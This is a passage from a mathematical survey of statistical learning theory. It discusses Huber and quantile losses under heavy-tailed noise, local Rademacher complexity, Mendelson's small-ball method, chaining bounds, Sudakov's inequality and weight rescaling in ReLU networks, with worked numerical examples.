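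They also mention earlier bounds for median-of-means at p = 2 that use the Rademacher complexity, and say they know of no explicit value for this complexity in linear regression with heavy tails. The local Lipschitz condition gives an explicit value whenever E L² is finite. For absolute error, E L² is finite if the inputs have finite second moments.

### Huber loss and its bias

Changing the loss is another way to limit the influence of outliers. Huber loss with threshold τ is u²/2 for a prediction error u of size at most τ, and τ|u| − τ²/2 for larger errors. Its slope is at most τ in absolute value, so the loss is τ-Lipschitz in the prediction. For linear predictors, L(z) = τ‖x‖. Once the loss of the zero prediction is subtracted, the chained bound requires only that the inputs have finite second moments, however heavy the tails of the labels. With the heavier-tailed inputs of the running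 example, the contraction lemma bounds the expected largest gap by 0.0063τ at a million data points.

Lederer (2020), in *Risk Bounds for Robust Deep Learning*, used this to obtain bounds for deep networks from second moments alone. The bound does not depend explicitly on the network's width, but its deviation term is proportional to 1/δ. At δ = 0.01 and a million data points, the general version of this term is 23.6τ times a measure of the size of the noise and the class.

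Ding and colleagues reduce the dependence on δ to √(ln(1/δ)), even for noise with infinite variance. Their Theorem 4.3 covers bounded ReLU networks and noise whose p-th moment given x is at most v_p. For every sufficiently large Huber parameter τ, it bounds the root-mean-square distance to f⋆ by a statistical error, the approximation error of the class and a bias of order v_p/τ^(p−1). An earlier analysis depended logarithmically on 1/δ only when τ was not too large. The deviation term still grows with τ, so the guarantee weakens as Huber loss approaches squared loss.

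For finite variance and moderate τ, the statistical error is of order √(τ/ñ), where ñ is n divided by (KW)² ln(KW) for a network of depth K and width W. Balancing this error against the bias gives τ = ñ^(1/(2p−1)) and a rate of ñ^(−(p−1)/(2p−1)). At p = 2 this is ñ^(−1/3), compared with ñ^(−1/4) for least squares. For infinite variance, the statistical error is of order τ/√ñ, and the best rate is ñ^(−(p−1)/(2p)), the same as for least squares. The Huber exponent jumps from 1/4 just below p = 2 to 1/3 at p = 2, which suggests that the infinite-variance bound is not sharp. These rates also require a very large sample, because ñ is n divided by about 1.6 million for depth 5 and width 100.

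The bias arises because minimising Huber loss estimates a value between the median and the mean of y given x. *Understanding Robust Machine Learning for Nonparametric Regression with Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Feng and Wu, 2025) illustrates this with skewed noise that has mean zero and median −0.25. Its density is e^(−(t+1/4))/2 for t ≥ −1/4 and e^(2(t+1/4)) for t < −1/4. If the class is rich enough, Huber regression converges to a function that is too low by 0.117 at τ = 1, by 0.019 at τ = 3 and by 0.003 at τ = 5. More data cannot remove this bias unless τ grows with n. The bias vanishes when the noise is symmetric around zero.

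A predictor with small excess Huber risk can therefore still have a systematic prediction error. Feng and Wu argue for measuring the distance to f⋆ instead, and show that the excess Huber risk matches the squared distance up to a term of order τ^(−2(p−1)), which is the square of the bias term in Theorem 4.3.

### Quantile loss

Quantile loss at level q is qu for a positive error u = y − f(x) and (1 − q)|u| for a negative one. Its expected value is smallest when f(x) is the q-quantile of y given x, so q = 1/2 gives the median. The loss has slope at most 1 in absolute value, and quantiles exist even when the mean does not.

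For deep quantile regression, Ding and colleagues prove a rate of ñ^(−1/2), up to logarithms and approximation error, without any moment assumption on y. They assume instead that the density of y given x is bounded, and bounded away from zero near the quantile. The rate is faster than any for heavy-tailed least squares because quantile regression estimates a quantile rather than the mean. These can differ substantially: the Pareto variable with tail t^(−3/2) has median 1.59 and mean 3. Someone who needs the expected cost of a rare failure therefore cannot use the median instead.

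### When the plain average is enough

An upper bound on a trained predictor's risk does not require a robust estimator if the loss is nonnegative, because one-sided concentration holds even with infinite variance. The sample mean is also adequate at moderate confidence levels if the variance is finite, and for large classes whose complexity already determines the rate. For convex problems, *Non-Asymptotic and Non-Lipschitzian Bounds on Optimal Values* (Tong, Liu and Royset, 2025) uses the sample mean to derive confidence bounds for the lowest achievable risk, without assuming light tails or a global Lipschitz constant.

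Robust estimators are useful when an error in either direction matters, for example when estimating the risk itself or comparing ERM with the best predictor. They help most when the variance is infinite or δ is very small, and they also help for small classes with heavy-tailed noise, where the noise determines the rate. Huber loss is often the more practical choice because it keeps a convex problem convex for linear predictors, whereas a median of convex functions is generally not convex. But if the goal is the mean and only 1.5 moments are finite, halving the worst-case error takes about eight times as much data with any estimator.

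## Faster rates near the best predictor

A uniform bound covers every predictor in the class, including bad ones that training would never select, so it is a poor way to compare ERM with the best predictor θ⋆. In the running example, the labels are pure Gaussian noise, now with variance σ², and the excess risk of θ is ‖θ‖². Least squares has an expected excess risk of about σ²d/n, which is 0.00001 for σ = 1, d = 10 and a million data points. The contraction lemma with a separate constant for each data point bounds the same quantity by 0.054, and this bound falls only like n^(−1/2).

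The sample average of the excess loss ⟨θ, x⟩² − 2y⟨θ, x⟩ has a standard deviation of 0.0024 when ‖θ‖ = 1, but only 0.000006 when ‖θ‖ = 0.003, the typical length of the least-squares solution. A supremum over the whole ball includes the larger fluctuations, even though they come from clearly bad predictors. *Local Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005) points out that, in general, the complexity of the whole class cannot give a rate better than n^(−1/2). It therefore uses localisation, which measures complexity only over predictors close to θ⋆.

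### Balancing complexity and radius

Let f⋆ be the best predictor in the class, and let the distance between two predictors be the root-mean-square difference of their predictions. Suppose that, for every predictor within squared distance r of f⋆, the true excess risk exceeds the empirical one by at most ψ(r). The empirical excess risk of ERM is never positive, so its true excess risk e is at most ψ evaluated at its squared distance from f⋆. If this squared distance is at most Be for some constant B, then e ≤ ψ(Be). When ψ grows more slowly than linearly, only small values of e satisfy this inequality. The largest is r/B, where r is the largest solution of r = Bψ(r).

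The inequality "squared distance ≤ B × excess risk" is the Bernstein condition. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L in the prediction, the variance of the excess loss is at most L² times the squared distance, so the condition also bounds the variance by a multiple of the excess risk. For squared loss and a convex class it holds with B = 1. To see this, expand the excess risk of f:

R(f) − R(f⋆) = E(f(x) − f⋆(x))² + 2E(f(x) − f⋆(x))(f⋆(x) − y).

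Because the class is convex, a small step from f⋆ towards f stays in it. Such a step cannot lower the risk, so the last expectation is not negative.

The condition can fail if the class is not convex. Suppose the class contains only the constant predictions 1 and −1, and the labels are Gaussian with variance 1 and mean 1/√n. The prediction 1 has the lower risk, by 4/√n, but the sample mean is negative with probability 16%, and ERM then picks −1. The expected excess risk of ERM is therefore of order n^(−1/2). If the class also contains every constant between −1 and 1, the expected excess risk is of order 1/n.

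Bartlett and colleagues turn the balancing argument into a theorem for predictions in [−1, 1]. Let ψ(r) be at least BL times the Rademacher complexity of the predictors with L²E(f − f⋆)² ≤ r. They require ψ to be sub-root, which means that it is nonnegative and never decreases, while ψ(r)/√r never increases. Unless it is zero everywhere, such a function has exactly one positive fixed point r⋆ = ψ(r⋆). With probability at least 1 − δ, ERM satisfies

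R(f̂) − R(f⋆) ≤ 705 r⋆/B + (11L + 27B) ln(1/δ)/n.

The proof uses a concentration inequality of Michel Talagrand instead of McDiarmid's. For functions with variance at most r, the leading deviation term in Talagrand's inequality is √(2r ln(1/δ)/n), which shrinks as the ball shrinks. McDiarmid's inequality depends only on the range of the functions, so it would add a term of order n^(−1/2) however small the ball is.

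For linear predictors in d dimensions, take inputs with identity covariance. The ball is then L²‖θ − θ⋆‖² ≤ r, and its complexity is its radius √r/L times the expected length of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ, which is at most √(d/n). Hence

ψ(r) = B√(rd/n),  r⋆ = B²d/n,

and the excess risk is at most 705Bd/n plus the deviation term. This has the right order, d/n, but a large constant. For example, take inputs of length 1 in uniformly random directions in 10 dimensions, ‖θ‖ ≤ 1/2 and |y| ≤ 1/2, so that L = 2 and B = 1. At a million data points the local complexity term is 0.007, whereas the global bound on the expected excess risk is 2/√n = 0.002. The local term becomes smaller only above 12 million points. Bartlett and colleagues attribute the 705 to a technical obstacle in the proof, without which it would be 7.

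For larger classes, chaining bounds the local complexity by an entropy integral that runs only up to √r. If the metric entropy is of order ε^(−a) with a < 2, the integral is of order r^((2−a)/4), and the fixed point is of order n^(−2/(2+a)). For Lipschitz functions on an interval, a = 1 and the rate improves from n^(−1/2) to n^(−2/3). If a > 2, the finest scales contribute most of the chaining sum, so shrinking the ball hardly reduces the complexity and the rate stays at n^(−1/a).

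Localisation gives faster rates for the excess risk, but not for the gap between R̂ and R, which is typically of order n^(−1/2) even for a single fixed predictor. Bartlett and colleagues bound the risk itself with a term of order r⋆, but they multiply the empirical risk by K/(K − 1) and the complexity term by K, for a chosen K > 1. With an empirical risk of 1 and K = 100, the first factor alone adds about 0.01. Such a bound is useful mainly when the training error is close to zero.

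### Where the argument fails for unbounded regression

Mendelson (2014), in *Learning without Concentration*, identifies two steps that need bounded data: Talagrand's inequality, which requires bounded functions, and contraction, which requires a single Lipschitz constant for the loss. Even when the data are bounded, contraction replaces the actual noise with a worst-case constant. Mendelson's example has d independent bounded coordinates with variance 1, parameters with Σᵢ|θᵢ| ≤ W, and noise of standard deviation about σ ≤ W. Once n exceeds a constant times d², the classical local theorem bounds the squared distance to θ⋆ by a multiple of W²d/n, while the correct order is σ²d/n. The classical bound therefore does not go to zero as the noise does. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the two rates differ by a factor of 100.

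A direct calculation for the running example shows how the worst-case constant enters. Let the class be the ball ‖θ‖ ≤ W. For a predictor with ‖θ‖² = r, the true excess risk exceeds the empirical one by at most

r‖I − Σ̂‖ + 2√r ‖(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ‖,

where ‖I − Σ̂‖ is the largest eigenvalue of I − Σ̂ in absolute value. It is roughly 2√(d/n), or 0.006, and the other norm is roughly σ√(d/n). The linear term makes this function grow faster than √r, so it is not sub-root. The smallest sub-root function above it on the whole class is 2(W + σ)√(rd/n), whose fixed point is 4(W + σ)²d/n. But the sub-root step is unnecessary. In the inequality r ≤ 0.006r + 2σ√(rd/n), one can subtract 0.006r from both sides, which leaves r ≤ 4σ²d/n, up to about 1%.

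*Towards Optimal Problem Dependent Generalization Error Bounds in Statistical Learning Theory* (Xu and Zeevi, 2020) builds a general method on this observation. The method requires only a nondecreasing function ψ that bounds the deviation for each fixed radius. A union bound over the squared radii r₀, 2r₀, 4r₀, … then extends the bound to all predictors, with ψ evaluated at no more than twice a predictor's own squared radius. If the largest squared radius is a million times r₀, the union bound replaces δ by about δ/21, which adds about 3 to ln(1/δ). For heavy-tailed regression, Xu and Zeevi apply concentration to truncated functions and recover Mendelson's rates with some restrictions removed.

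### The lower tail of a quadratic

Mendelson's own proof separates the two parts of the empirical excess risk. With ξᵢ = f⋆(xᵢ) − yᵢ, it equals

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f⋆(xᵢ))² + (2/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ(f(xᵢ) − f⋆(xᵢ)).

ERM cannot select a predictor whose empirical loss exceeds that of f⋆. To show that it selects one close to f⋆, it is therefore enough to show that the quadratic part outweighs the noise part for predictors far from f⋆. The quadratic part needs only a lower bound, and heavy tails do not prevent one, for the same reason as with nonnegative losses.

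The small-ball condition is what the lower bound needs. It requires constants u > 0 and q > 0 such that, for every difference h of two predictors,

P(|h(x)| ≥ u‖h‖) ≥ q,

where ‖h‖ is the root mean square of h. On a sample, about qn points then satisfy h(xᵢ)² ≥ u²‖h‖², and the chance that fewer than half as many do is exponentially small in n. The average of h² is therefore at least qu²‖h‖²/2. The condition prevents h from being almost zero except on rare events, but sets no limit on how large h can be there. It holds, for instance, if (E|h|ᵖ)^(1/p) is at most a fixed multiple of ‖h‖ for some p > 2.

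To cover all predictors at once, Mendelson replaces the count of large values with a sum of ramps. A ramp is a function of |h| that rises from 0 to 1 between two thresholds. It is bounded and Lipschitz no matter how heavy the tails of h are, so McDiarmid's inequality and the contraction lemma apply.

For squared loss and a convex class, the theorem uses two radii. At radius β, the local complexity of the predictors drops to a fixed fraction γ of the radius. At radius α, the complexity of the products ξᵢ(f(xᵢ) − f⋆(xᵢ)) drops to a fraction γ of the squared radius. With high probability, ERM lies within 2 max(α, β) of f⋆. For d linear parameters and identity covariance, the complexity of the predictors at radius ρ is about ρ√(d/n). This is at most γρ at every radius once n ≥ d/γ², so β = 0. The complexity of the products is about σρ√(d/n), which equals γρ² at ρ = σ√(d/n)/γ. The bound on the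 squared distance is therefore of order σ²d/n. In the original running example the labels have no noise, and the theorem correctly gives zero error.

The squared distance is still of order σ²d/n for the heavy-tailed inputs from the previous section for which E L² is infinite and the global bounds fall only like n^(−1/3), provided the noise is independent of x and has finite variance. The small-ball condition holds for these inputs because ⟨v, x⟩/‖v‖ has the same distribution for every v. With only second moments, however, the bound on the squared distance grows like 1/δ.

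The theorem's constants are poor. In the running example with σ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the best γ the theorem allows is about 0.005, and the bound on the distance is then about 2, twice the radius of the class. The bound becomes informative only above four million data points, while the direct calculation with Σ̂ gives about 0.01 at one million.

The theorem also bounds the distance to f⋆, which can be much smaller than the excess risk. *Chaining Bounds for Empirical Risk Minimization* (Balázs, Szepesvári and György, 2018) discusses an example that includes constant predictions of at most 1/2 for labels with mean 1. Predicting 0.49 instead of the best constant, 1/2, gives a squared distance of 0.0001 but an excess risk of 0.0101.

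Rare features cause a different problem. If an input coordinate is nonzero with probability p, a difference h that depends only on this coordinate has q ≤ p, so the constants get worse as p falls, even though the data are bounded. *Extending the small-ball method* (Mendelson, 2017) removes the requirement that one pair of constants work for the whole class, and applies the result to ERM under a Bernstein condition.

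### Chaining the excess risk

Balázs and colleagues avoid the small-ball condition and bound the excess risk directly. Let Z be the excess loss of a predictor on one data point, with mean m. Instead of comparing m with the sample average of Z, they compare a fraction of m with it, for example m/2. They need a constant b such that, for all predictors whose excess risk is not negligible,

E exp((m/2 − Z)/b) ≤ 1.

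If Z has variance V and b is large, the logarithm of the left-hand side is approximately −m/(2b) + V/(2b²), which is negative for b > V/m. The Bernstein condition bounds V/m, so the same b can work for every predictor. A union bound over N predictors then adds a term b ln(N/δ)/n, instead of one of order √(ln(N/δ)/n).

In the running example with σ = 1, the condition holds on the whole unit ball with b = 5. A cover of radius 10⁻⁶ has ln N ≤ 145, and the union bound gives 2 × 5 × (145 + 4.6)/1,000,000 = 0.0015. By the local Lipschitz condition, variation within the balls adds less than 0.0001. The excess risk of least squares is therefore at most about 0.0016 with 99% confidence. This bound is about 70 times the true 99% value of 0.000023, but the global bound was 0.054 and held only on average.

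For larger classes, Balázs and colleagues use this union bound at one coarse scale ε and ordinary chaining at finer scales. When the entropy is ε^(−a) with a < 2, the union bound contributes a term of order ε^(−a)/n and the chaining contributes one of order ε^(1−a/2)/√n. The two are equal at ε = n^(−1/(2+a)), which again gives the rate n^(−2/(2+a)).

For linear least squares with sub-Gaussian inputs and labels, their excess risk bound is of order d/n up to logarithms. The bound still applies when features are rare, because a truncation argument moves the ratio E h⁴/(E h²)² inside a logarithm. The factor multiplying d/n can depend on the largest slope in the class as well as on the noise. Heavy-tailed labels violate the exponential condition, because −Z contains the term 2y⟨θ, x⟩.

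Peter Grünwald and Nishant Mehta treat the two tails of Z separately. One condition controls the lower tail, where a worse predictor looks better than f⋆. Their "witness" condition controls the upper tail by requiring that a fixed share of each predictor's excess risk come from data points where Z is moderate. This still allows Z to take very large positive values. According to Balázs and colleagues, the 2016 version of this work gives no rate for their test problem, a linear regression with Gaussian noise, one Gaussian feature and one rare feature.

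### A condition on the estimator

The Bernstein condition concerns every predictor in the class. Kanade, Rebeschini and Vaškevičius (2024) replace it, in *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition*, by a condition on the trained predictor alone. The offset condition, in its simplest form, is

R̂(f̂) − R̂(f⋆) ≤ −(γ/n) Σᵢ (f̂(xᵢ) − f⋆(xᵢ))².

ERM with squared loss over a convex class satisfies it with γ = 1, by the convexity argument above applied to the sample. The negative term then enters the supremum as a penalty on predictors far from f⋆, and no explicit ball is necessary. For d linear parameters with identity covariance, write w = (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ. Over unrestricted v, the penalised complexity is

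E sup_v {⟨w, v⟩ − γ‖v‖²} = E‖w‖²/(4γ) = d/(4γn),

which has the fast rate without a fixed-point equation. Kanade and colleagues include both an empirical and a population penalty, prove a high-probability bound, and show that their offset complexity never exceeds the local Rademacher complexity.

Jean-Yves Audibert's star estimator satisfies the offset condition with γ = 1/18 even when the class is not convex. It first runs ERM, then minimises the empirical risk over all line segments from that solution to other members of the class. When the class contains only the constants 1 and −1, the estimator searches the whole interval between them and so avoids the n^(−1/2) rate.

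The theorem still assumes bounded labels and predictions, but the inputs may have any distribution if, for example, linear predictions are clipped to [−1, 1]. Kanade and colleagues describe the bounded and heavy-tailed settings as complementary, since even a bounded variable can violate the moment conditions used in the small-ball method.

| Analysis | Tail assumption | Main condition | Rate for d linear parameters |
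|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues | bounded labels and predictions | Bernstein | d/n |
| Mendelson (2014) | finite second moments | convex class, small-ball | σ²d/n, for squared distance |
| Xu and Zeevi | heavy tails allowed | curved loss | recovers Mendelson's |
| Balázs and colleagues | sub-Gaussian inputs and labels | Bernstein | d/n, up to logarithms |
| Kanade and colleagues | bounded labels and predictions, any inputs | offset condition | d/n |

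Of these five approaches, only those of Mendelson and of Xu and Zeevi apply to heavy-tailed labels. If the noise has infinite variance, least squares converges more slowly than d/n, as in the results of Ding and colleagues.

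## How far the bound is from the true gap

Localisation improves bounds on the excess risk, but a guarantee based on the training error still needs a bound on the gap itself. In the running example, with y = 0 again, we can calculate the largest gap and compare it with the 4.43 from the chained Rademacher bound.

The largest gap is 1 minus the smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix Σ̂. For large n, √n(I − Σ̂) behaves like a symmetric matrix W whose entries are Gaussian and, apart from the symmetry, independent, with variance 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The gap of a unit vector v is then ⟨v, Wv⟩/√n. For two unit vectors u and v, the difference between their gaps has variance

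4(1 − ⟨u, v⟩²)/n ≤ 4‖u − v‖²/n.

The right-hand side equals the variance of the increments of the linear process 2⟨g, v⟩/√n, where g is a standard Gaussian vector. By the Sudakov–Fernique comparison theorem, a Gaussian process with smaller increments has a smaller expected supremum. The supremum of the linear process is 2‖g‖/√n, so the expected largest gap is at most about 2√(d/n), or 0.0063. This estimate becomes exact as the dimension grows, but in 10 dimensions the true average is about 0.0053.

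At d = 10, the chained bound is about 701 times 2√(d/n) and more than 800 times the true average. The first ratio is 64√(d² + 2d) in d dimensions, which rises to 6,464 at d = 100.

### Where the factor of 700 comes from

The table starts from the chained bound and removes one source of looseness at a time.

| Change to the argument | Bound falls by a factor of | Bound after the change |
|---|---|---|
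| None | | 4.43 |
| Measure distances between losses on the sample, without L | 6.3 | 0.70 |
| Evaluate the entropy integral numerically | 2.1 | 0.33 |
| Run one chain from the centre of the ball | 3.5 | 0.097 |
| Use the exact supremum of a linear process instead of the entropy integral | 4.4 | 0.022 |
| Consider only predictors with ‖θ‖ = 1 | 1.7 | 0.013 |
| Work with the gap directly, without symmetrisation | 2 | 0.0063 |

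Only the factor of 6.3 depends on the dimension. It comes from the local Lipschitz constant L(x) = 2‖x‖². The loss changes that fast only if θ and the change in θ both point along x. Since different data points lie in different directions, no pair of predictors differs by that much on all of them.

To see how far apart two losses really are, write a = θ₁ − θ₂ and b = θ₁ + θ₂. The difference between the losses is ⟨a, x⟩⟨b, x⟩, and for standard Gaussian inputs

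E ⟨a, x⟩²⟨b, x⟩² = ‖a‖²‖b‖² + 2⟨a, b⟩² ≤ 12‖a‖².

The root-mean-square distance between the losses is therefore at most 3.5‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, whereas the bound from the root mean square of L is 21.9‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. In d dimensions the ratio of the second bound to the first is √((d² + 2d)/3), so using L loosens the bound by a factor of order d. In one dimension the two bounds are equal, because all inputs lie on the same line.

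The next two factors are the reductions in Birrell's constant described earlier, from 32 to 15.3 and then to about 4.4. After these reductions, the entropy integral is still 4.4 times as large as the exact supremum of a linear process.

Restricting θ to unit vectors does not change the maximum, since a quadratic function of θ with a positive maximum on the ball reaches it on the sphere. For unit vectors, ⟨a, b⟩ = 0, and the constant falls from 3.5 to 2. Symmetrisation overestimates the expected largest gap by its full factor of 2 in this example. For large n, the matrix (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ has the same distribution as I − Σ̂ plus a random multiple of the identity that averages to zero. The Rademacher complexity therefore equals the expected largest gap, and the symmetrisation bound is twice the complexity.

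The contraction lemma with a separate constant for each data point gives a bound of 0.044, which lies between these bounds and is larger than 2√(d/n) by a factor of 2√(d + 2), or 6.9. The lemma replaces ⟨θ, x⟩² by 2‖x‖⟨θ, x⟩, which treats one of the two factors ⟨θ, x⟩ as if θ pointed along x and keeps the other. This loses a factor of order √d instead of d.

### Measuring distances on the sample

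In Birrell's proof, the Lipschitz constant enters only when a cover of the parameters replaces the cover of the loss vectors. At that point one can use a smaller number. In the running example, let

Λₙ² = 4 max_u (1/n) Σᵢ ⟨u, xᵢ⟩⁴,

where u ranges over unit vectors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, two loss vectors are at most Λₙ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ apart, and the rest of the proof gives

Rad(ℓ∘Θ; S) ≤ Λₙ Cₙ(Θ).

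The original bound has Lₙ in place of Λₙ, where Lₙ² = (4/n) Σᵢ max_u ⟨u, xᵢ⟩⁴. Lₙ is computed by maximising over the direction u separately for each data point and then averaging, whereas Λₙ uses the single direction that maximises the average. With Λₙ, the bound is about 111 times 2√(d/n) in every dimension, provided that n is much larger than d².

That proviso is needed because each data point contributes ‖xᵢ‖⁴/n, roughly d²/n, to the average in its own direction. In the running example, the largest of a million points contributes only about 0.002, compared with an average of 3. Heavier tails make this contribution larger. For the inputs whose length has the Pareto tail t⁻⁵, the average is 4.5, and the largest point typically adds 2.3 in its own direction. This raises Λₙ from about 4.2 to 5.2, still far below the 26.8 from L.

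Finding Λₙ for a network would require maximising over all pairs of parameters in the class, whereas L follows from bounds on the norms of the layers.

### Sudakov's lower bound

With the right distance, chaining gives the correct dependence on d and n in the running example. For other sets the entropy integral has the wrong order, though Vladimir Sudakov's lower bound limits how large the error can be.

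Let X_t be a Gaussian process whose increments have standard deviation d(s, t), and let M(ε) be the largest number of points in T that are more than ε apart. Then, for a universal constant c > 0 and every ε,

E sup_t X_t ≥ c ε √(ln M(ε)).

M(ε) independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation ε/√2 have pairwise differences with standard deviation ε, no larger than that of the process's increments between the M(ε) separated points. By the comparison theorem, their expected maximum is therefore a lower bound on the expected supremum of the process, and for large M it is about ε√(ln M).

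Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Gaussian Width of Convex Sets via Integral Decompositions*, derive the inequality from statistical estimation instead. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an unknown point of a convex set T and estimate the point by the element of T nearest to the noisy observation. The mean squared error is at most σ times the expected supremum of ⟨g, t⟩ over T. If that supremum were too small, the estimator could tell M(ε) separated points apart at a noise level where that is information-theoretically impossible. Their proof gives c = 1/(4√2) when M(ε) is at least 16.

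For the linear process on the unit ball in 10 dimensions with a million data points, Sudakov's inequality with this constant gives a lower bound of 0.00024. The true value is 0.0031, and Dudley's integral gives an upper bound of 0.014.

Up to constants, Sudakov's bound is the area of the largest rectangle under the graph of √(ln N(ε)), while Dudley's is the whole area under it. By Sudakov's bound, each level of the chain contributes at most a constant times the true supremum, so Dudley's bound is too large by at most a factor proportional to the number of levels that matter. In k dimensions, the levels finer than 1/√k of the diameter together add little more than a constant times the diameter, which is at most a constant times the supremum. That leaves about log₂(√k) levels, or 10 for a million parameters, so the entropy integral is too large by at most a factor of order ln k. This is far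 less than the factor of order d by which the Lipschitz constant L loosens the bound in the running example.

### Ellipsoids

The standard example of a set whose entropy integral is loose is an ellipsoid, the set of t with Σᵢ tᵢ²/aᵢ² ≤ 1. It arises in linear prediction when the input coordinates are uncorrelated with unequal standard deviations aᵢ. The unit ball of parameters is then an ellipsoid with semi-axes aᵢ under the root-mean-square distance between predictions.

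The supremum of ⟨g, t⟩ over the ellipsoid is √(Σᵢ aᵢ²gᵢ²), and its mean is at most √(Σᵢ aᵢ²). If the semi-axes are in decreasing order, Dudley's integral is of order Σᵢ aᵢ/√i. For aᵢ = 1/√i and a million coordinates, Σᵢ aᵢ² and Σᵢ aᵢ/√i are both about 14.4. The mean supremum is therefore at most about 3.8, while Dudley's bound is of order 14.4.

Dudley's integral overestimates the supremum over the ellipsoid because it takes the worst point at each scale separately, while a single point t must satisfy Σᵢ tᵢ²/aᵢ² ≤ 1 across all scales at once. Suppose the coordinates are grouped into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, …, and each block could contribute s to the supremum if t were zero outside it. If t divides the constraint equally among m blocks, each contributes s/√m, and the total is s√m. Dudley's integral allows every block the full constraint, which gives sm.

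Liu (2025), in *Simple and Sharp Generalization Bounds via Lifting*, works this out for aᵢ = i^(−β), which corresponds to functions with smoothness β. As β falls towards 1/2, the true supremum grows like 1/√(2β − 1) and Dudley's bound like 1/(2β − 1). At β = 0.51 these expressions are about 7 and 50. For the excess risk of ERM, Liu's method and localising Dudley's integral both give the rate n^(−2β/(2β+1)), but the coefficient is of order 1/√(2β − 1) with Liu's method and 1/(2β − 1) with Dudley's integral. Liu notes that older methods based on localised complexity can also reach the smaller coefficient.

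Pathak and Zhivotovskiy give a statistical criterion for when Dudley's entropy integral is loose. For a symmetric convex set, the expected supremum equals half the integral of R(σ)/σ² over all noise levels σ, where R(σ) is the nearest-point estimator's mean squared error at the centre of the set. Up to constants, Dudley's integral has the same form, but with R(σ) replaced by the minimax error, which is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve over the set. Dudley's integral is therefore loose when, at many noise levels, the centre is much easier to estimate than the worst point.

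### Generic chaining

Michel Talagrand's generic chaining repairs the entropy integral by following one point through all scales. Let T₀, T₁, T₂, … be finite approximations of T, where T_j has fewer than 2^(2ʲ) points, and let d(t, T_j) be the distance from t to the nearest of them. Define

γ₂(T) = inf sup_t Σ_j 2^(j/2) d(t, T_j),

where the infimum is over all such sequences of approximations. Moving the supremum inside the sum gives Dudley's bound. The majorising measure theorem states that γ₂(T) equals the expected supremum of a Gaussian process up to universal constants. Xavier Fernique proved the upper bound and Talagrand the lower one. *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity II* (2016) gives a short proof of the lower bound that relies on Sudakov's inequality.

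The theorem does not say how to find good approximations, which is difficult even for ellipsoids. For convex sets, van Handel (2015), in *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity*, constructs them by a simple optimisation. Let B be a symmetric convex set and ‖·‖_B the norm whose unit ball is B. For each s > 0, approximate a point x of B by the y that minimises

‖y‖_B + s‖x − y‖.

As s increases, the minimum rises from 0 to at most 1, and its slope is the approximation error ‖x − y‖. For every x, the error therefore integrates to at most 1 over all s, so no point can be hard to approximate at every scale.

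The remaining step is to cover the approximating points, which can form a much thinner set than B. For an ellipsoid with semi-axes aᵢ, they lie in an ellipsoid with semi-axes saᵢ². Covering these thin sets with ordinary covering numbers gives the correct √(Σᵢ aᵢ²), without having to guess a sequence of approximations.

Dudley's integral is looser for the set of θ with Σᵢ|θᵢ| ≤ 1, which is common in sparse regression. A linear function reaches its maximum over this set at one of the 2d corners, so the expected supremum of ⟨g, θ⟩ is at most √(2 ln(2d)) by the maximal inequality. Dudley's integral is of order (ln d)^(3/2), because it also includes a contribution from covering the averages of many corners. It is therefore too large by a factor of ln d, the most that Sudakov's inequality allows. *Generic chaining and the l1-penalty* (2012) finds a similar extra factor of ln n in an application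 to regression.

Van Handel's method gives the right order for this set, but if the corners θᵢ = ±1 are shifted slightly along the diagonal, the bound returns to (ln d)^(3/2), although the true supremum is still of order √(ln d). Fernique proved that the entropy integral is already sharp, up to a constant factor, for stationary Gaussian processes, in which a symmetry that preserves distances can carry any point to any other. In the running example, the Gaussian approximation to the gap is stationary on the unit sphere because rotations preserve all the variances, so chaining loses only a constant factor there.

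Liu extends this case to arbitrary finite sets by working with long sequences of points in which each point appears with a prescribed frequency. The process on these sequences is stationary under permutations of their entries, so Dudley's integral is sharp for it. For the original set, the metric entropy in the integral becomes the least mutual information (a measure of statistical dependence) between a random point and an approximation of it at the given accuracy. The resulting integral matches the supremum up to constants.

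### Random signs in place of Gaussian variables

Because the Rademacher complexity uses random signs, even γ₂ is too large for some classes. Suppose a million predictors each have loss 1 on a different data point and loss 0 on the others. The largest signed average is 1/n, since no sign exceeds 1. It would be about 4.9/n with Gaussian variables in place of the signs.

Talagrand conjectured that a particular combination of two simple bounds is always sharp for random signs, up to constants. To form it, one splits each loss vector into two parts, bounds the first by the sum of its absolute values and the second by generic chaining, and chooses the best split. Witold Bednorz and Rafał Latała proved this Bernoulli theorem in 2014. *A Bayesian Proof of the Bernoulli Theorem* (Liu and Zadik, 2026) gives a more direct proof, and an internal OpenAI model independently found another. The split is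 natural for heavy-tailed losses because a few very large entries can go into the part that needs no chaining.

### Rescaling the weights of a network

For a ReLU network, the bound also depends on which weights represent the predictor. In the two-layer network f(x) = ⟨v, relu(Ux)⟩, multiplying U by λ > 0 and dividing v by λ leaves the predictor and its gap unchanged.

Suppose that y = 0 and that the norm limits are just large enough for the given weights, with ‖U‖ ≤ λ and ‖v‖ ≤ 1/λ. The Lipschitz constant from the earlier calculation is then L(x) = 2√(λ² + λ⁻²) ‖x‖². The complexity bound also scales with the radius of the ball containing the parameters, √(λ² + λ⁻²), so it is proportional to λ² + λ⁻². The bound is about 50 times its λ = 1 value at λ = 10 and about 5,000 times that value at λ = 100.

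A different norm on the parameters removes this effect. If we measure the distance between two networks by the larger of ‖U₁ − U₂‖/λ and ‖v₁ − v₂‖λ, the parameter set becomes a unit ball and L(x) = 4‖x‖² for every λ. Birrell's theorem allows any norm, so it still applies.

Rescaling individual hidden units can still change the bound. Suppose there are 100 hidden units, each with incoming weights of norm 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 0.1, so that ‖U‖ = ‖v‖ = 1. Multiplying one unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises ‖U‖²‖v‖² from 1 to 1.97, which almost doubles the bound. One can avoid this by rescaling each unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal norm, which minimises ‖U‖‖v‖, and then choosing the norm limits. Rescaling does not change the path products of Gonon and colleagues.

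### Constants, dimension and rate

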